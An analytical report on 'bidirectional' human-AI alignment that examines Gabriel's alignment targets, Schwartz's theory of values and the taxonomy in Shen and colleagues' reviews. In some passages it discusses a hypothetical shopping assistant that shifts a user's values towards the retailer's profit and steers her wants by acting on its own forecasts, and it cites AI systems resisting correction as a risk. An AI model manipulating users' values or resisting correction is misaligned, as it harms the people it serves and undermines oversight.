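# What "Aligning Humans to AI" Can Mean in Bidirectional Alignment Frameworks

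## What does it mean to align AI with people, and people with AI?

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values that the relevant people intend it to. In 1960, before the term was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel (2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, what it ought to do and who gets to decide.

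Since 2024, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and neighbouring fields have argued for a wider notion of alignment that covers two directions, which they call bidirectional alignment. The AI-to-human direction means fitting AI to humans. The human-to-AI direction, which proponents also call "aligning humans to AI", means helping people adjust their understanding, judgement, behaviour or values to AI. Only the first direction is familiar, and it is far from obvious that one word can cover both.

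### Six targets for an AI system

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Predicting text well does not make the model helpful or safe, so developers train it further. In a common method, they show raters two responses to the same prompt, turn the raters' choices into a numerical reward, and adjust the model's internal settings so that its output receives a higher reward. The raters' choices are evidence of something people want. Gabriel's paper distinguishes six things that an AI system could aim at, and an ordinary case shows how much they differ.

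Suppose Joan, who is short of money, tells an AI shopping assistant to keep her weekly grocery bill under £60. If the assistant follows only her *instructions*, it could buy nothing, or spend £59 on rice. Researchers broadly agree that AI should not be this literal. Gabriel gives a real example from the racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

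Joan meant that the assistant should feed her household for £60. An assistant that follows her *intentions* orders a week of normal meals, which requires understanding much that she left unsaid. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing this gap between what people say and what they mean, but he sees limits to relying on intentions. A system that acts much faster than people can direct it will face situations that nobody has formed an intention about. Intentions can also be mistaken or harmful. For example, Joan may have misread her bank statement and be cutting back on food for no reason.

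The assistant could look at what Joan does instead of what she says. *Revealed preferences* are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Joan's order history includes a lot of crisps, so the assistant buys crisps. The data for this approach already exist, and welfare economists have long studied the method. But many different aims could explain the same record. Joan may like crisps, her son may, or the shop may discount them on Fridays. Her record also doesn't cover situations she has never faced, such as emergencies.

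Gabriel's deeper objection is that revealed preferences have no clear authority. People want things that harm them, and some want others to be harmed. Preferences can also be adaptive, formed by adjusting to limited options rather than by judging what is good. Gabriel draws here on the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do. If Joan has been poor for years, she may not buy fresh fruit because she long ago stopped thinking of it as something for her. An assistant that learns from her purchases will infer that she does not want fruit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, although existing methods rely heavily on them.

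One repair is to aim at *informed preferences*, meaning what Joan would want if she were rational and had the facts. She does not know how much salt her ready meals contain, and she would buy others if she did. The assistant can then no longer simply infer her preferences from her behaviour. It has to correct them, and somebody has to decide what counts as a correction. Information also does not prevent every bad choice. Gabriel follows David Hume in holding that a person can reason well about means, know everything relevant, and still pursue an end that harms her.

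An assistant that served Joan's *interests* would buy what is good for her, whether or not she would choose it. Gabriel finds less disagreement about what is good for people than one might expect, since most accept that health, nutrition, education, autonomy and social ties belong to a good life. But Joan is not entitled to everything that is in her interest. If the shop's website mistakenly priced salmon at a penny, an assistant that served only her interests might buy all of it.

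The last target is *values*. Gabriel defines an assistant with this target as one that does what morality requires, as determined by a person or a society. Joan thinks it wrong to make animals suffer for cheap food, so the assistant doesn't buy the cheapest eggs, even though they are just as nutritious. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can combine the other targets, letting Joan direct the assistant while limiting what it may do for her. He concedes that it is hard to decide which values to use and who selects them. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, without first finding the one true moral theory.

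All six targets leave Joan as she is and change the basket.

### What a value is

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a systematic review of more than 400 papers, adopts the sixth target and draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz for its account of values. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz lists five features of values on which he finds wide agreement. A value (1) is a belief, (2) concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, (3) holds across particular situations, (4) guides how a person chooses or evaluates actions, people and events, and (5) ranks higher or lower than the person's other values. By these criteria, he says, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

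The third feature, that values apply across situations, does the most to distinguish values from preferences and attitudes. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey (2023) text on Schwartz's theory, matters at work, at school, in sport and among friends. A preference ranks particular options, and it can change without any change in values. An attitude is broader than a preference but still has a definite object. According to Schwartz (2022), attitudes and norms, unlike values, usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* distinguishes attitudes, which evaluate something, from ordinary factual beliefs, which describe it.

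Joan, for example, believes that lentils cost less than mince, prefers mince to lentils, has a negative attitude towards the supermarket's loyalty card, and values the welfare of animals. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If she starts buying lentils, she may have learned something about prices, grown tired of mince, or come to care more about cattle. Her purchases would look the same in each case, which is a reason for caution about inferring a change of values from a change in behaviour.

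Schwartz's survey measures values more directly. Respondents rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The 1994 article draws on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students, and Schwartz notes that the evidence covers only contemporary literate cultures. He groups the values into ten types, some of which conflict. For example, seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others.

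Shen and colleagues quote Schwartz's first four features of values and leave out the fifth, the ranking, though they mention priorities among values elsewhere. The ranking matters for any claim about aligning people to AI. Joan could still care about both animals and thrift but swap their order, and for Schwartz that would change her system of values. Someone who checked only whether she still held each value would miss the change.

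Shen and colleagues also use "human values" sometimes to mean what is right and sometimes to mean what people care about, because they take their target from Gabriel and their definition from Schwartz. Gabriel's sixth target is about what an agent morally ought to do. Schwartz's list includes power, achievement and pleasure, and a person can sincerely rate social power as supremely important without thinking that morality requires anyone to provide it. An AI system could satisfy one meaning without satisfying the other. In what follows, a value is, as Schwartz defines it, a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations and guides choices.

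### The case for a second direction

Shen and colleagues criticize earlier work on alignment as static and one-way because it takes human goals as given, without asking how they develop, and expects only the AI to adjust. They argue that people also change as they use AI. One study they cite found that an AI assistant changed how writers saw their writing, how they wrote and how well they wrote, which created new requirements for the next generation of assistants. Another found that explanations AI developers considered effective did not help people trying to detect an AI system's errors. They use such examples to argue that many risks and failures appear only when people and systems interact, and that research should therefore give equal emphasis to how people adapt. In *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) revised the argument in September 2025 and described feedback loops in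 which AI systems and human responses keep influencing each other.

The best evidence on whether it is fair to criticize alignment research as static comes from a later, independent review. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against a set of questions. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 53% treated values as static.

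Only the last figure bears on the charge, and it is the weakest of the three. Two annotators scored each paper, and they agreed on whether it treated values as static or dynamic only 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.133 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their rubric also counted a paper as static if it did not explain how values change, so some of the 53% may not have addressed the question. The figure for preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement, but the sample is skewed towards work on preferences. The annotators started from four much-cited papers and collected work that cites them, and three of the four are about training AI on human preferences or feedback. Philosophers had also given change some attention. Gabriel's discussion of adaptive preferences, for example, is about how circumstances shape what people want. So "often static" seems a reasonable description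 of the technical literature, but less so of the field as a whole.

Even if the criticism that alignment is static were fully deserved, it would not show that alignment is one-way, because an AI system can adapt to people's changing values without people adapting to it. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) agree that values evolve and that static alignment is inadequate. They propose building AI that reasons about values over the long term and adapts as those values shift, which is alignment wholly in the AI-to-human direction. If Joan becomes a vegetarian in March, her assistant should stop ordering mince then, but this does not imply that Joan should adjust to the assistant.

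The argument also needs the claim that AI use itself changes people. Shen and colleagues write that AI use influences people's thinking and behaviour, "which in turn alters their values". The writing study they cite bears on only part of this claim, because it concerned perceptions, behaviour and performance, none of which is a value in Schwartz's sense.

Describing how AI changes people is also different from recommending what to do about it. If AI does change people's values, one might respond by helping people adapt, protecting them from the influence, or redesigning the system so that it no longer has that influence. Gabriel warns more generally that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do. AI's influence on people is not by itself a second kind of alignment.

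The argument does succeed on one point. As the example of the useless explanations shows, someone who cannot tell when an AI system is wrong needs to learn something. None of the six targets covers that need, because all six describe what the AI should do. Shen and colleagues are right that this omission matters. They present their proposal as a way to give people more control, since people who understand a system can spot risky behaviour and stop it.

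The framework joins the two directions in a loop. In the AI-to-human direction, people specify what they want, and developers use those specifications to train, steer and customise AI systems. In the human-to-AI direction, people adapt their thinking and behaviour to AI, and researchers and designers help them understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to it. "Humans" includes people who never use AI but are affected by it. The definition does not list values among the things people should adapt, but the supporting argument includes the claim that using AI alters them.

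### Four blanks in "X is aligned to Y"

To say whether the second direction is really alignment, one needs a test that does not depend on who proposed it. The following test is original analysis and does not come from Shen and colleagues or from any of the other authors. It starts from the observation that "X is aligned to Y" leaves four things for the speaker to fill in:

1. What adjusts?
2. What does it adjust to?
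3. What counts as success?
4. Whose standard applies?

The fourth question is separate from the second. When a commuter sets her watch by the station clock, the watch adjusts to the clock, and success means that both show the same time. If the clock is five minutes slow, she misses her train even though her watch matches it, because the standard that mattered to her was the railway's timetable and the clock was only a stand-in for it. Much of the debate over Gabriel's six targets has this form. An assistant that matches Joan's order history exactly may still fail her, since her past behaviour was only a stand-in for something else.

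In ordinary AI alignment, the first blank is easy to fill because the AI system is what adjusts. The six targets are rival answers for the second. Even technical work often leaves the fourth blank empty. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed did not refer to any specific group whose values the AI should follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people too. Bidirectional alignment therefore inherits this open question from the first direction, in addition to any it raises itself.

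Aligning people with AI also requires saying what in a person is to be aligned, since beliefs, habits of judgement, ways of working and values do not all adjust to the same kind of thing. An older idea in philosophy, direction of fit, helps to separate at least the two extremes, beliefs and values. A belief should match the world, whereas the world should come to match a desire or a value.

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), quoted in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, and that difference is the only mistake, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if they differ from the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy,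 the detective deals with a mismatch by changing his notes.

Joan's beliefs about her assistant are like the detective's notes, and she should change them if they misdescribe it. For example, she may think it compares prices across every shop in town when it checks only one chain. Her values are like the shopper's list, so a difference between them and the assistant's objective is not evidence that she has made a mistake. She may care about animal welfare, for instance, while the retailer has built the assistant to maximise its own profit.

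This is consistent with Schwartz's definition of values as beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, but these are beliefs about what is desirable, and they don't describe the assistant's objective. Schwartz's preferred wording in the same article is "desirable transsituational goals", which makes values like the shopper's list. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that could make such beliefs true. If there are, Joan's view of animals could be false, but that would depend on how people should treat animals, not on the retailer's profit target.

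A second difficulty is that philosophers dispute direction of fit itself. Sobel and Copp mainly criticize Michael Smith's proposal that a belief tends to disappear when a person perceives that things are otherwise, whereas a desire tends to persist and move the person to act. They offer counterexamples. Nicole keeps believing in God although she grants that the problem of evil makes it appear that there is none. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win as soon as they start losing. Sobel and Copp also argue that the account is circular, because explaining what kind of perception drives out a belief requires the very idea of belief that the account is meant to explain. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, raises a similar problem for Lloyd Humberstone's rival analysis and proposes to understand the difference between belief and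 desire normatively, in terms of what ought to happen. Sobel and Copp think that normative versions are circular in the same way.

These objections count against using direction of fit to define what beliefs and desires are. The test requires only that people should assess the two differently, which Sobel and Copp accept. They hold that beliefs should be judged by standards of evidence and desires by standards of practical reason. Joan's wants may well drift towards whatever the assistant puts in front of her, just as Sue, their fickle football fan, shifts her support to the winning team. That would be a fact about Joan's psychology and would not show that her earlier wants were errors. Her values could still be criticised as cruel, inconsistent with one another, or bad for her, but under the test a mismatch with a machine's objective does not count as a criticism of them.

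The four blanks come out as follows for the watch and for three things that could happen between Joan and her assistant.

| Case | What adjusts | What it adjusts to | What counts as success | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commuter sets her watch | The watch | The station clock | Both show the same time | The railway's timetable |
| The assistant learns what Joan means by her requests | The assistant's orders | Joan's intentions | She would have picked the same basket | Joan's |
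| Joan learns that the assistant checks only one chain | Joan's belief | What the assistant actually does | She predicts its behaviour correctly | The evidence, which anyone can check |
| Joan comes to care less about animals because the assistant keeps offering cheap meat | Joan's values | The assistant's objective | Her choices agree with its offers | Unclear: the retailer's, or Joan's own, and if hers, from before or after the change |

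In the last row, Joan and the assistant agree by the end, so it would be natural to call them aligned, but that word can easily hide the empty cell. Agreement is symmetrical, since if her choices match its offers, its offers also match her choices. Aligning one thing to another has a direction. Setting the watch by the clock is a different act from setting the clock by the watch, even though both end up showing the same time.

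Suppose a retailer's shopping assistant spends June to December learning what Joan cares about, and ends up offering her what she would have chosen anyway. Suppose instead that it keeps offering what earns the retailer most, and over the same six months Joan comes to want it. By December, its offers match her choices perfectly in both cases, so a definition of two-way alignment that considered only the match would have to accept both. To tell whether the assistant or Joan changed, one would need to know what Joan cared about in June.

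## What do the reviews list under "aligning humans to AI"?

Very little in the published lists resembles Joan's change of heart about animals, which makes "aligning humans to AI" sound alarming. The fullest list is in the 2024 review by Shen and colleagues. Most of its entries concern what people know about AI, how critically they treat its output, and how they work with it. Others, such as regulation and job losses, are not things people do to fit in with AI.

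### How the list came about

Shen and colleagues began with 34,213 papers, mainly from conferences in human-computer interaction, machine learning and natural language processing. Nearly all appeared between January 2019 and January 2024. They narrowed these to 2,136 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, then to 411 by checking the papers against six questions.

By their description, a paper needed to match only one keyword to pass the search. Because the keywords include "model", "algorithm" and "evaluation", that rule would have let through most papers at a machine learning conference, but only 6% of the pool passed. The actual search was probably stricter, but it is unclear how. The keywords cover trust, explanation, interaction and feedback, but not education, literacy, adaptation or change in people.

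The six questions had more influence on the result, and none of them is about how people should change. Four are about the AI: which human values researchers have aligned models with, how to model those values, how to build them into development, and how to adapt AI to groups whose values differ. Of the other two, one is about how studies have improved people's understanding and evaluation of AI alignment, and the other is about how to design interfaces that help people and AI collaborate.

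The human half of the taxonomy has a great deal on understanding and judgement but no category for changes in values. This is unsurprising given the six questions used to select papers. A study of whether explanations help people spot a system's errors would easily have been included. A two-year study finding that chatbot users came to care more about achievement and less about tradition would have answered none of the six questions, so it would have had no obvious way into the collection, however good it was. The gap therefore does not show that nobody studies such changes, or that Shen and colleagues decided they don't belong.

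This is an acceptable procedure, since researchers who do qualitative reviews often draw their categories from the papers they read. Shen and colleagues later added papers and categories from two AI ethics conferences to fill gaps, and they acknowledge that their sample leans towards computing and leaves out much of psychology and the social sciences. But a taxonomy built this way records what computing researchers have worked on. Putting half of it under the heading "aligning humans to AI" adds a claim about the work's purpose that the original researchers may not have shared. For example, someone who tested explanations in 2020 was probably not trying to align humans to AI.

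After settling the framework, two of the review's authors independently marked which of the framework's categories each paper investigated, and they agreed with a probability of 0.78. This is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If two coders each tick a category at random for one paper in ten, they will still match 82% of the time, mostly because both left it blank. Unless the figure excludes shared blanks, it is hard to know how impressive 0.78 is. It also measures whether people could apply the categories consistently, not whether the categories belong under "alignment".

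### Four readings of the phrase

"Aligning humans to AI" could mean at least four things:

- *Understanding*: people learn how an AI system works. They acquire a better mental model, meaning a working picture of what the system does, how, and when it fails.
- *Judgement*: people get better at deciding when to accept what the system produces. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
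- *Behaviour*: people change how they do something so that it goes better with AI.
- *Values*: people change what they think desirable, or how they rank the things they think desirable.

Joan could do any one of these without the others. She might learn that the assistant checks only one chain and keep accepting every basket it proposes. She might know nothing about how it works and still notice that it has ordered nine litres of milk. She might start writing her shopping list in the format it handles best without changing what she wants.

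Shen and colleagues divide "aligning humans to AI" differently, into "cognitive adjustment" and "adaptive behavior". The first combines understanding with judgement, and neither has a specific place for values.

### Learning about AI and judging it

The cognitive half concerns how people might learn to "perceive, explain, and critique AI". Shen and colleagues' *education and training* category covers AI literacy (the competencies that people without a technical background need to use AI well) and courses that teach people to work with AI. Their *sensemaking and explanations* category covers research on how people interpret a system's workings and on ways to explain its outputs to them. Both categories fit the understanding reading. Shen and colleagues found far more work on explaining why a system made a particular decision than on teaching general skills, and they call literacy under-investigated.

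One reason the reviews give for helping people understand AI is that it lets them specify more clearly what they want. When Joan learns that the assistant ignores the word "usually", she can give it clearer requests, and the orders it places will then match her intentions better. In this case, a change on the human side is a means of aligning AI to humans.

*Trust and reliance* covers whether people decide to trust a system, how far they rely on it in practice, and how they choose which AI tools to adopt. The labels are confusing because Shen and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for people's decision to trust a system and "AI reliability" for how far people rely on it, although both words normally describe the system itself. The difference matters because people can rely heavily on an unreliable system. The paper's definition of trustworthiness also doesn't require the trust to be deserved.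 However, Shen and colleagues warn elsewhere against blind reliance, and that warning makes the category one about judgement.

The part about adoption instead emphasizes that people adopt or reject AI according to its benefits and risks and how well it fits their needs and preferences. If Joan tries the assistant for a week and goes back to walking round the shop, she has adopted selectively. It would be strange to say that she had failed to align with the assistant, since it had to suit her.

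*Ethical considerations and auditing* has the same feature. People look for bias, privacy violations and possible misuse, and they check that deployed systems work as intended and comply with the law. This takes judgement, so the category fits that reading, but when an auditor finds a fault, the usual remedy is to change the system. Shen and colleagues describe critical thinking in general as comparing one's picture of the AI with one's own mental model to see whether the AI is behaving rationally and ethically. In that comparison, the person's standards stay fixed and the AI has to meet them.

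Only one category in this half, *re-calibrating cognition to align with AI*, mentions alignment in its title. It covers people updating their mental model of how the AI operates and adjusting their trust to fit its performance. Shen and colleagues add that when an AI is not aligned with humans, people should adjust their confidence in it to match its capability and track record.

This recommendation is sensible, but its name is misleading. Suppose Joan finds that a third of the assistant's "best price" claims are false, and starts checking them all. She has recalibrated her confidence to match the assistant's record, as the review advises, so she now agrees with it less often. Someone who heard only that Joan had "aligned with the AI" would probably assume she agreed with it more.

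### Working with AI

The behavioural half begins with collaboration, which Shen and colleagues divide according to whether AI acts as an assistant, a partner or a tutor.

The assistant category mixes the two directions. Language models that interpret people's requests adapt to the user. Tools that help people write better prompts (the instructions they type into a language model) change the user's habits, although the tool does some of the adapting. The last item is AI-assisted decisions, where people have to work out when to accept a recommendation, which is closer to judgement than to behaviour.

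Partnership fits the behaviour reading better. People delegate tasks to AI, exchange knowledge with it, and do familiar things, such as communicating, in new ways because an AI now mediates between them and others. Shen and colleagues observe that most of the studies assumed an AI less capable than its user, and they call for work on AI with similar or superior abilities. With such AI, it would be harder to say who should defer to whom.

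The tutor category fits none of the readings. An AI tutor can help someone learn to program or practise public speaking. The learner changes by getting better at these skills, and the AI is only the means, as a textbook is for someone learning French.

### Sorting the categories

The table sorts the review's categories under the four readings. The sorting is this report's own analysis, not the review's. Categories that contain several kinds of thing are sorted by their main purpose. The last row comes from the agenda for future research.

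| Category in the 2024 review | Typical contents | What changes | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | AI literacy, courses | What people know about AI | Understanding |
| Sensemaking and explanations | Explanations of outputs | People's picture of a system | Understanding |
| Trust and reliance | Trusting, relying on and adopting AI | How readily people follow or use a system | Judgement |
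| Ethical considerations and auditing | Finding bias, checking systems in service | People's assessment, then the system | Judgement |
| Re-calibrating cognition | Updating mental models, adjusting trust | Beliefs about a system and confidence in it | Understanding and judgement |
| AI as assistant | Interpreting requests, help with prompts, advice on decisions | Working habits, and partly the AI | Behaviour, in part |
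| AI as partner | Delegation, co-design, AI-mediated tasks | Who does what, and how | Behaviour |
| AI as tutor | Lessons in coding or social skills | Skill in some other subject | None |
| Impacts on individuals and groups | Decisions, creativity, privacy, authorship | Whatever AI happens to affect | None: effects |
| Impacts on society | Misinformation, education, relationships and norms, jobs | Whatever AI happens to affect | None: effects |
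| Reactions: regulation, oversight, checklists | Laws, monitoring, ethical guidelines | AI systems and their developers | None: AI-to-human direction |
| Reactions: shifts in acceptance | Trends in public and organisational attitudes | Attitudes to AI | None: effects |
| Evaluation | Team performance, workload, surveys, usage data | Nothing, since these are measurements | None |
| Eliciting human values | Interfaces that draw out what people care about | The AI's information about people | None: AI-to-human direction |

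None of the categories belongs under "values". The closest is impacts on relationships and norms, where Shen and colleagues include changes in cultural norms. But norms can change while values stay the same. For example, it may become normal to send condolences written by a chatbot without anyone caring less about the bereaved.

### Effects, rules and measurements

The two categories of impacts list effects of AI rather than changes that anyone recommends. They include the spread of misinformation, the loss of privacy and the displacement of workers. If the supermarket replaces Joan's sister with a self-service till, AI has changed her life and she may have to adjust, but she has not been aligned to anything. Neither has someone who believes a fabricated news story. Shen and colleagues study impacts to inform policy, education and other interventions, which is a good reason to study them,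 but some of those interventions would aim to prevent the impacts.

Impacts fit poorly under "aligning humans to AI" because "aligning" implies a result that counts as success. A list of consequences doesn't define such a result, since a rise and a fall in misinformation are both impacts. It is reasonable to argue that an account of human adaptation has to include the conditions people adapt to, but that would justify a chapter on impacts in a book about living with AI, not counting them as alignment.

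Shen and colleagues list regulation and policy under aligning humans to AI, but these make AI fit human requirements, which is what they call aligning AI to humans. Laws on AI restrict what developers and deployers may do, and checklists for responsible AI list what they should check. Shen and colleagues put monitoring and human oversight of algorithms in the same group because these give people more control over AI. The category was a late addition, from the ethics conferences they consulted to fill gaps. It may have ended up in the human half simply because it describes something that societies do.

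It is easy to confuse who acts with what changes. When a parliament passes an AI law, legislators act and AI systems have to change. When a company runs a course on the limits of chatbots, the company acts and its employees change. The taxonomy sometimes goes by who acts and sometimes by what changes.

The confusion is clearest in the agenda for future research, where Shen and colleagues list eliciting "nuanced and contextual human values" under aligning humans to AI. They propose interfaces that draw them out in conversation, and systems that form hypotheses about people's unstated values from their interactions and test them as they go. Joan would answer questions about animals, price and salt, and the assistant would use her answers to order better food. Her values may become clearer to her as she answers, but the purpose of the questions is to inform the assistant. By the four-part test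 of what adjusts, to what, with what result and by whose standard, this is ordinary AI alignment. The 2025 version keeps the proposal almost word for word but drops the label that assigned it to the human direction.

Evaluation can show whether an attempt to help people has worked, for example by comparing a human-AI team with a person working alone, asking users how tired they feel, or surveying public opinion. It is necessary to the whole project, but it is not itself a way of aligning people.

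### From "to" to "with"

The definition changed when the paper moved to the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2024, Shen and colleagues wrote that aligning humans to AI "investigates human cognitive and behavioral adaptations to AI" and supports people in understanding, critiquing, collaborating with and adapting to AI advancements. In the 2025 version, they write instead that it "supports human agency". The aim is for people to think critically when they use AI, collaborate effectively with it, and adapt society's approaches to maximise its benefits for humanity.

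The 2024 and 2025 definitions differ in three ways. The 2024 wording describes a field of research, while the 2025 wording describes a kind of help. A study showing that office workers had become dependent on a chatbot would fit the 2024 definition because it investigates a behavioural adaptation to AI, but it would not fit the 2025 one because it supports nobody's agency. The 2024 definition also has people adapting to AI, whereas the 2025 one has them adapting "societal approaches", which could mean rewriting exam rules or labour law. Finally, only the 2025 definition includes a standard of success, namely human agency and benefit to humanity.

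The third change is the most valuable, because it gives a reason to reject some adaptations. Suppose Joan has stopped reading labels because the assistant seems to know best. This is a behavioural adaptation like any other under the 2024 definition, but under the 2025 definition one can object that it weakens her agency. The 2025 definition leaves agency undefined, so it is unclear how much this objection rules out. A retailer could argue that Joan is freer than before, since she spends no time on shopping and can overrule any order she dislikes.

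Shen and colleagues had presented the framework from the start as a way to give people more agency and control, and the 2025 revision moved that aim into the definition. This supports a charitable reading of the earlier wording and suggests they never meant to recommend every sort of adaptation.

However, the taxonomy hardly changed. The human half of the 2025 table still lists misinformation, job displacement, regulation and evaluation. The contents now fit the definition less well, since few people would say that job displacement supports human agency.

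The wording also moved from "to" towards "with", though not consistently. The abstract and the definition in the 2025 version speak of aligning humans *with* AI, while the introduction and the heading of the relevant section keep *to*. In the abstract on the NeurIPS site, Shen and colleagues also write "with", and explain the phrase as support for "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to AI technologies. The category "Re-calibrating cognition to align with AI" became "Calibrate Cognition to Align AI" in the 2025 table, which taken literally means that people adjust their thinking to align the system. The change is probably a slip, but the new title describes what auditors do better than the original did.

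Both "aligning humans to AI" and "aligning humans with AI" describe changing the humans, just as aligning a shelf with a window frame means moving the shelf. "With" may have been chosen because it sounds more mutual. If the aim is to help people keep control of AI, neither wording expresses it, and "supports human agency" would be more accurate.

### Humans and AI that "co-adapt"

In 2025 the framework's proponents also organised a special interest group at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. More than 100 people came to the CHI session, and the workshop received more than 100 submissions. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), written for the CHI session, calls for a "bidirectional, interconnected mode" of alignment. Its abstract explains what is wrong with a one-way process but does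 not specify what would change in people.

*Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a CHI workshop proposal by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), describes a reciprocal process in which humans and AI "co-adapt". People should be able to "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems". In the 2024 review, people recalibrated their own trust, whereas in the proposal they recalibrate the AI. One of the proposal's stated goals is to let people shape, critique and recalibrate generative AI in real time.

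"Evolve alongside" is vaguer. It could mean that people acquire new skills as AI improves, or that their outlook changes as the technology does. The proposal's four themes are the choice of values to guide alignment, the design of interfaces, the evaluation of alignment and its social impacts, and the "co-evolution" of humans and AI, and they do not settle which meaning is intended. Most of the questions under them concern how people can steer AI, or what researchers should measure. One is how to "uplift and retain human agency", in keeping with the NeurIPS definition. Another is how to measure bidirectional alignment at all, so its proponents still regarded the criterion of success as an open question in 2026.

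These texts are not independent support for the 2024 framework, because Hua Shen and Tiffany Knearem are the first two authors of all of them. The attendance figures show that many researchers find the idea attractive, but not that they agree on what it means.

*Co-Alignment* (2025) introduces Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, a method in which the human and the AI both adapt during a shared task, instead of the AI simply conforming to human preferences. On a collaborative navigation task, the method succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for one-way baselines. It also did 23% better on a measure of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, though one might expect an AI that influences its partner to be less safe.

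But the "humans" in this experiment were artificial surrogates, and the parties communicated through discrete signals, not ordinary language. The results show that two artificial parties can coordinate better when both adapt. They provide little evidence about whether people would adapt in the same way, whether they would want to, or what else would change in them if they did. In a navigation task, both parties also have the shared goal of arriving, so it makes sense to count any adaptation that gets them there as an improvement. Joan and the retailer have no shared goal of that kind.

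*Co-Alignment* acknowledges the ethical problem of an AI that actively shapes human behaviour. Its method includes a limit based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The paper treats this limit only as a technical bound and leaves open how much influence over human thinking is appropriate.

### What the reviews say about changing values

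In the 2024 review, Shen and colleagues make claims of three different strengths about AI's effect on values. The strongest, already quoted, is that AI use alters people's values. In their introduction they write more cautiously that an evolution of values "may arise" through continued use of AI, and in their research agenda they describe AI's impact on human values as uncertain and in need of continuous examination. The 2025 version has a similar tension within a single section, where they first state that AI advancements influence human actions and values, then repeat that the impact on values remains uncertain.

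The reviews' evidence supports the cautious versions of the claim, that AI may alter human values, and the way they selected papers could hardly support a stronger one. The stronger version, that AI certainly alters values, would support the argument better, because an account of alignment that left this out would be seriously incomplete. The cautious version implies only that the question should be studied.

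Under the heading of adapting humans and society to AI, Shen and colleagues propose tools for verifying AI outputs, ways for people to learn from AI systems more capable than they are, and research on how values and behaviour are changing. They suggest that developers might forecast how human values will develop and prepare AI systems to adapt in advance, but neither version recommends that people change their values to suit AI.

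That suggestion has its own difficulty, because a system that people use every day can help produce the values it predicts. Suppose the assistant forecasts that Joan will care less about animal welfare next year and prepares by offering her more cheap meat now. The forecast may then come true partly because the assistant acted on it. So an AI that "adapts to" future human values might be steering them, and the framework has no category that would distinguish the two.

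Another review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), treats changes in values mainly as a danger. The team searched Scopus for computer science papers up to November 2023 and analysed 172, 85 of them in full. A single coder labelled the papers, so there is no agreement figure to compare with 0.78. They began without fixed categories, as Shen and colleagues partly did, and arrived at six themes, including teamwork between humans and artificial agents.

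Like Shen and colleagues, McKinlay and colleagues treat alignment as an ongoing process "between humans and autonomous agents" rather than a one-off adjustment of a machine. The process aims to express and implement abstract values in different contexts, within the cognitive limits of both parties and amid conflicting demands from different groups. But McKinlay and colleagues list AI's influence on human values among the risks that motivate alignment research, along with unpredictable systems and systems that resist correction. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, the worry that long interaction with autonomous agents may damage people's moral abilities. They also see a danger that AI will reinforce values people would otherwise have outgrown.

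One review uses the way values shift as people use AI as part of the case for a second direction of alignment, while the other treats it as something alignment should guard against. These positions are compatible, but they suggest different responses. For McKinlay and colleagues, values change at several speeds, and the system must adapt to them. The values relevant to a care robot can change as it moves from a patient's room to a relative's. A social media user may decide that she now cares more about her mental health than about entertainment, and her recommendations should change accordingly. Societies' values change over decades or centuries, as they did when people came to reject duelling as a defence of honour, and for changes on that scale people need to be able to replace the system.

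McKinlay and colleagues argue that alignment should not simply mean that one party's value system, whether the human's or the AI's, is "subsumed by another's". AI should therefore not always give way to people, because an artificial agent almost certainly acts for some other person or group. When Joan's concern for animals conflicts with her assistant's recommendation, she is in conflict with the retailer, which has its own interests and may be entitled to pursue some of them. McKinlay and colleagues call for careful compromise in such cases, and for openness about how it is reached, because designers and owners are better placed than users to build their own values into the system.

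## Is learning how an AI system works a way of aligning with it?

Understanding is the easiest of the four readings to recommend, since hardly anyone would object to Joan learning how her shopping assistant behaves. Whether this makes her "aligned" with it depends on what must match for the two to count as aligned.

### What an accurate mental model matches

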